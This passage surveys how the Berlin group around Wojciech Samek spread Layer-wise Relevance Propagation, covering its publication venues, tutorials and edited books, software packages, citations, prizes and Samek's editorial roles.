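| *IEEE TNNLS* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *Information Fusion* | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| *Scientific Reports* | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| *Nature Machine Intelligence* | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| *TMLR* | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Others | 3 | 8 | 4 |

(*IEEE TNNLS* is short for *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, and *TMLR* for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.)

Five of the eight early papers appeared in the first four journals. These five included the LRP paper, the derivation of its rules by deep Taylor decomposition and the first comparison of LRP with other heatmap methods. Reviewers for *PLOS ONE* assess whether research is sound but are not asked to predict its importance, so the journal's prestige is unlikely to have made LRP well known.

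Journals were slow to publish the group's work, but preprints let other researchers read it sooner. The group released its comparison of heatmap methods as a preprint in September 2015, and *IEEE TNNLS* published it in November 2017.

The group also reached machine learning researchers quickly through workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to a conference, often for short or unfinished work. Samek's list has seven papers on explanation at ICML and NeurIPS workshops between 2016 and 2020. One was a three-page account of deep Taylor decomposition at ICML in 2016, the year before the full paper came out in *Pattern Recognition*. Another, led by Binder, won the best paper prize at the same workshop.

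The early group also published at a selective conference. Its first paper on the horse classifier appeared in 2016 at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference.

Of the nine papers in the main conference programmes, four appeared at ICLR, three at ICML and two at NeurIPS. The first two were AttnLRP and Biecek and Samek's position paper, both at ICML in 2024. The three *TMLR* papers date from 2023 and 2025. *TMLR* began publishing only in 2022, so its absence from the earlier columns is not evidence of the group's preferences.

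The later work moved only partly to ICML, NeurIPS and *TMLR*, which together published 8 of the 31 papers counted for 2023–2026, or 12 with ICLR. Journals other than *TMLR* published 15, as many as in the previous four years. Samek kept publishing in journals and added conferences at about the time the group turned to language models and other transformers. The list does not show whether the new subject was the reason.

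Samek, who worked at a telecommunications institute, published regularly at signal-processing conferences, but mostly on subjects other than explanation. Between 2016 and 2022 he had ten papers in the proceedings of ICIP, a large image-processing conference. Only one was about explanation, and most of the others were about measuring image quality or compressing neural networks.

### Teaching other fields

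The group also taught explanation methods at signal-processing conferences. At ICASSP in New Orleans in March 2017, it gave a tutorial of a few hours for newcomers, called "Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks". A paper with the same title by Montavon, Samek and Müller, published in *Digital Signal Processing* in 2018, probably grew out of the tutorial.

Samek's page lists eight more conference tutorials on explanation up to 2021:

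| Year | Conference | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | GCPR | Pattern recognition |
| 2018 | CVPR | Computer vision |
| 2018 | MICCAI | Medical imaging |
| 2018 | ICIP | Image processing |
| 2019 | EMBC | Biomedical engineering |
| 2020 | ECML/PKDD | Machine learning and data mining |
| 2021 | CVPR | Computer vision |
| 2021 | ICML | Machine learning |

The last two tutorials were less prominent than the conference names suggest. The page's calendar lists the ICML tutorial as part of a workshop on explainable AI and the CVPR one as a workshop talk.

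Most of these audiences used neural networks but didn't specialise in the theory, and many worked with images, for which LRP already had rules. Samek also spoke to particle physicists at CERN in 2018 and to cosmologists in Switzerland in 2019. Invitations like these suggest curiosity about the method, but they don't show how many listeners went on to use it.

The group reached students through summer schools, including one at the Technical University of Denmark in 2017 and several international schools on deep learning. Samek has taught a two-part lecture course called "Responsible Artificial Intelligence" at TU Berlin since the winter of 2023/24. The researchers also demonstrated their work to the public at the CeBIT trade fair and at Berlin's Long Night of the Sciences in 2017. Fraunhofer HHI offers interactive demos of LRP on its website.

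### Two workshops and two books

In 2016, Samek helped organise workshops on interpreting neural networks at ICANN in Barcelona and ACCV in Taipei. In December 2017, the group held a NIPS workshop with Hansen and Vedaldi called "Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning – Now what?". The organisers reused most of that title for their 439-page book, *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, in 2019.

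Their next workshop was at ICML in July 2020, on extending explainable AI "beyond deep models and classifiers". Samek co-authored three of the papers presented there. One, led by Christopher Anders, was about finding false correlations in ImageNet and making a network unlearn them. It was an early public version of the group's work on removing Clever Hans behaviour, which appeared in *Information Fusion* in 2022.

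The workshop also produced a book, *xxAI – Beyond Explainable AI* (2022), which Samek and Müller edited with Andreas Holzinger, Randy Goebel, Ruth Fong and Taesup Moon. NFU Library's catalogue record *Samek, Wojciech* describes the book as the workshop's "revised and extended papers".

These two books account for the jump in chapters between 2019 and 2022. Samek wrote or co-wrote four chapters in the first and three in the second, so seven of his nine chapters from those years are in books he helped to edit. These seven include the group's standard overview of LRP and the chapter on LSTMs. Editing the books let the group explain its own methods at length alongside other people's, but a chapter in one's own book is weaker evidence of outside interest than an accepted conference paper.

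### Software

LRP is harder to program than a gradient, which every deep-learning package computes automatically, because its rules must work with the software in which the network was built. The group has released several packages to help:

| Package | Journal paper | Works with | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP Toolbox | 2016 | Caffe, Python | Compute LRP heatmaps |
| iNNvestigate | 2019 | Keras | Run LRP and other methods on the same network |
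| Quantus | 2023 | PyTorch, TensorFlow | Score explanations with many different tests |
| Zennit | 2026 | PyTorch | Compute LRP with a chosen rule for each layer |
| CoRelAy | 2026 | Python | Analyse the heatmaps of a whole data set |
| ViRelAy | 2026 | A web browser | Look through the results |

The first LRP package came out when Caffe was popular, and later ones supported Keras and then PyTorch as researchers switched to them. Developers have to adapt LRP again whenever its users change software.

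iNNvestigate made it easy to compare methods because the user could switch from LRP to a gradient method by changing a setting. Its first author was Maximilian Alber, later a co-founder of Aignostics.

Quantus offers tests besides pixel-flipping, for example whether an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly. A user who runs several may find that different methods score best on different tests. In 2023, Anna Hedström and colleagues, who built Quantus, therefore published a second tool, MetaQuantus, which measures how reliable the tests are.

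The last three packages work together. Zennit computes the heatmaps, CoRelAy groups them using methods such as the clustering in SpRAy, and ViRelAy displays the groups so a person can look for a copyright tag or another shortcut. Zennit's reference list also includes related methods from outside Berlin, such as Zeiler and Fergus's.

Anders, Neumann and colleagues described the software set in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, published in *PLOS ONE* in January 2026 after a 2021 preprint. They praise LRP's performance "provided the method is used to its full potential", so anyone who tries LRP once with unsuitable rules may underestimate it.

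### Citations

Fraunhofer HHI (2021) reported that the deep Taylor paper had 557 citations on Google Scholar in January 2021, less than four years after its journal publication. Essential Science Indicators, a separate database, placed it in the top 1% of engineering papers. Both figures show that many researchers knew the paper. But deep-learning papers probably collect more citations than most engineering papers, which makes the top 1% easier for them to reach. The 557 citations will also include some by the group itself.

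LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, the obvious methods to compare with LRP, have very probably drawn far more citations than LRP. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using a formula from game theory, and Grad-CAM makes coarse heatmaps from one of a network's later layers. LIME and SHAP have the practical advantage of working for almost any kind of model. An exact ranking would need counts from one database on one day, because Google Scholar includes theses and preprints that narrower databases leave out.

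Some papers that cite LRP are about subjects far from image recognition. IDEAS, a database of economics research, lists works that cite Bach and colleagues, among them a 2021 article by James Hansen on models for algorithmic trading and a 2025 paper by Olan and colleagues on supply chains. Papers often cite a well-known method only as background, so these citations don't prove that economists use LRP.

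According to *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023), the field's largest bursts of growth outside computer science came in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The share of papers by authors from two or more fields also rose. LRP appeared just before the first of these bursts and must have benefited from the demand, but figures for the whole field can't show how much of the growth any one group caused.

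The size of the field also depends on who counts as part of it. The 2018 paper *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* found that about a third of contributions came from researchers in fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with statements that can be partly true. This share is surprisingly large, since these researchers rarely come up in the debate about heatmaps.

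*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* gives a possible reason for such differences. Many papers fit common definitions of explainable AI without using the term. A search for the phrase in titles would miss the 2015 LRP paper and the deep Taylor paper, so a ranking of authors or institutions based on such a search would underrate the Berlin group's early work.

### Prizes

Samek and his colleagues have won several prizes for papers since 2020:

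| Prize | Paper | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Pattern Recognition* Best Paper Award, 2020 | *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2017) | Deriving LRP's rules |
| *Digital Signal Processing* Best Paper Prize, 2022 | *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2018) | Introduction to explanation methods |
| *Information Fusion* Best Paper Award, 2025 | *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2024) | Open problems in the field |
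| IEEE Signal Processing Society Best Paper Award, 2025 | *Deep Neural Networks for No-Reference and Full-Reference Image Quality Assessment* (2018) | Measuring image quality |

The first award is the best evidence for LRP's standing, because all five authors had worked on the original method and the committee honoured the paper's influence on machine learning. The second award was as much for teaching as for research. Fraunhofer HHI's *BIFOLD AI researchers receive DSP Best Paper Prize* (2022) calls the winning article a "tutorial paper" that gives newcomers recommendations and tricks as well as theory. The journal chose it from articles published in the previous five years.

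The other two awards have less to do with the Berlin group's explanation methods. Samek was the only member of the group who co-wrote the paper that won the *Information Fusion* award, though Fraunhofer HHI presents the award as a sign of Berlin's growing role in explainable AI. His co-authors came from many countries, and the paper sets out 28 open research challenges. The other award, reported in BIFOLD's *Best Paper Award for groundbreaking work on image quality assessment*, went to a paper that isn't about explanation. It describes a network that predicts how good a picture will look to people, for example after a streaming service has compressed it. Sebastian Bosse of HHI led that work, and Müller and Samek were co-authors.

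Part of the group won another prize without Samek. BIFOLD's *XAI 2025* reports that Simon Letzgus, Müller and Montavon received the best paper award at the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Istanbul in July 2025. Their paper is about models that predict a quantity, such as a price or an age, instead of a category. Unlike the journal prizes, this one came from a conference devoted to explanation, so the paper competed with others on the same subject.

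### Editorial posts

Samek was an associate editor of the journals *PLOS ONE*, *Pattern Recognition*, *Digital Signal Processing* and *IEEE TNNLS* between 2017 and 2025. He was also a senior editor of *IEEE TNNLS* from 2022 to 2024. An associate editor chooses reviewers for a paper and recommends whether the journal should accept it.

The group published most of its early papers on explanation in these same four journals. The 2015 LRP paper came out before he held any of the posts, so they can't be the reason *PLOS ONE* accepted it. The papers may instead have led to the posts, since journals often recruit their authors as editors.

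Two of the four journals later gave prizes to Samek's papers. His page lists a single range of dates for all four posts, so it is unclear whether he was an editor of *Pattern Recognition* in 2020 or of *Digital Signal Processing* in 2022. There is no sign that he took part in either decision, but a journal's prize is less independent if one of the winners is one of its editors.

He later served as an area chair, overseeing the reviews of a batch of papers, at the language-processing conference NAACL in 2021, at NeurIPS from 2023 to 2025 and at ICML in 2024 and 2025. In 2023 he was also programme chair of MLSP, an IEEE conference on machine learning for signal processing. According to BIFOLD, he is an elected member of the IEEE technical committee for that field.
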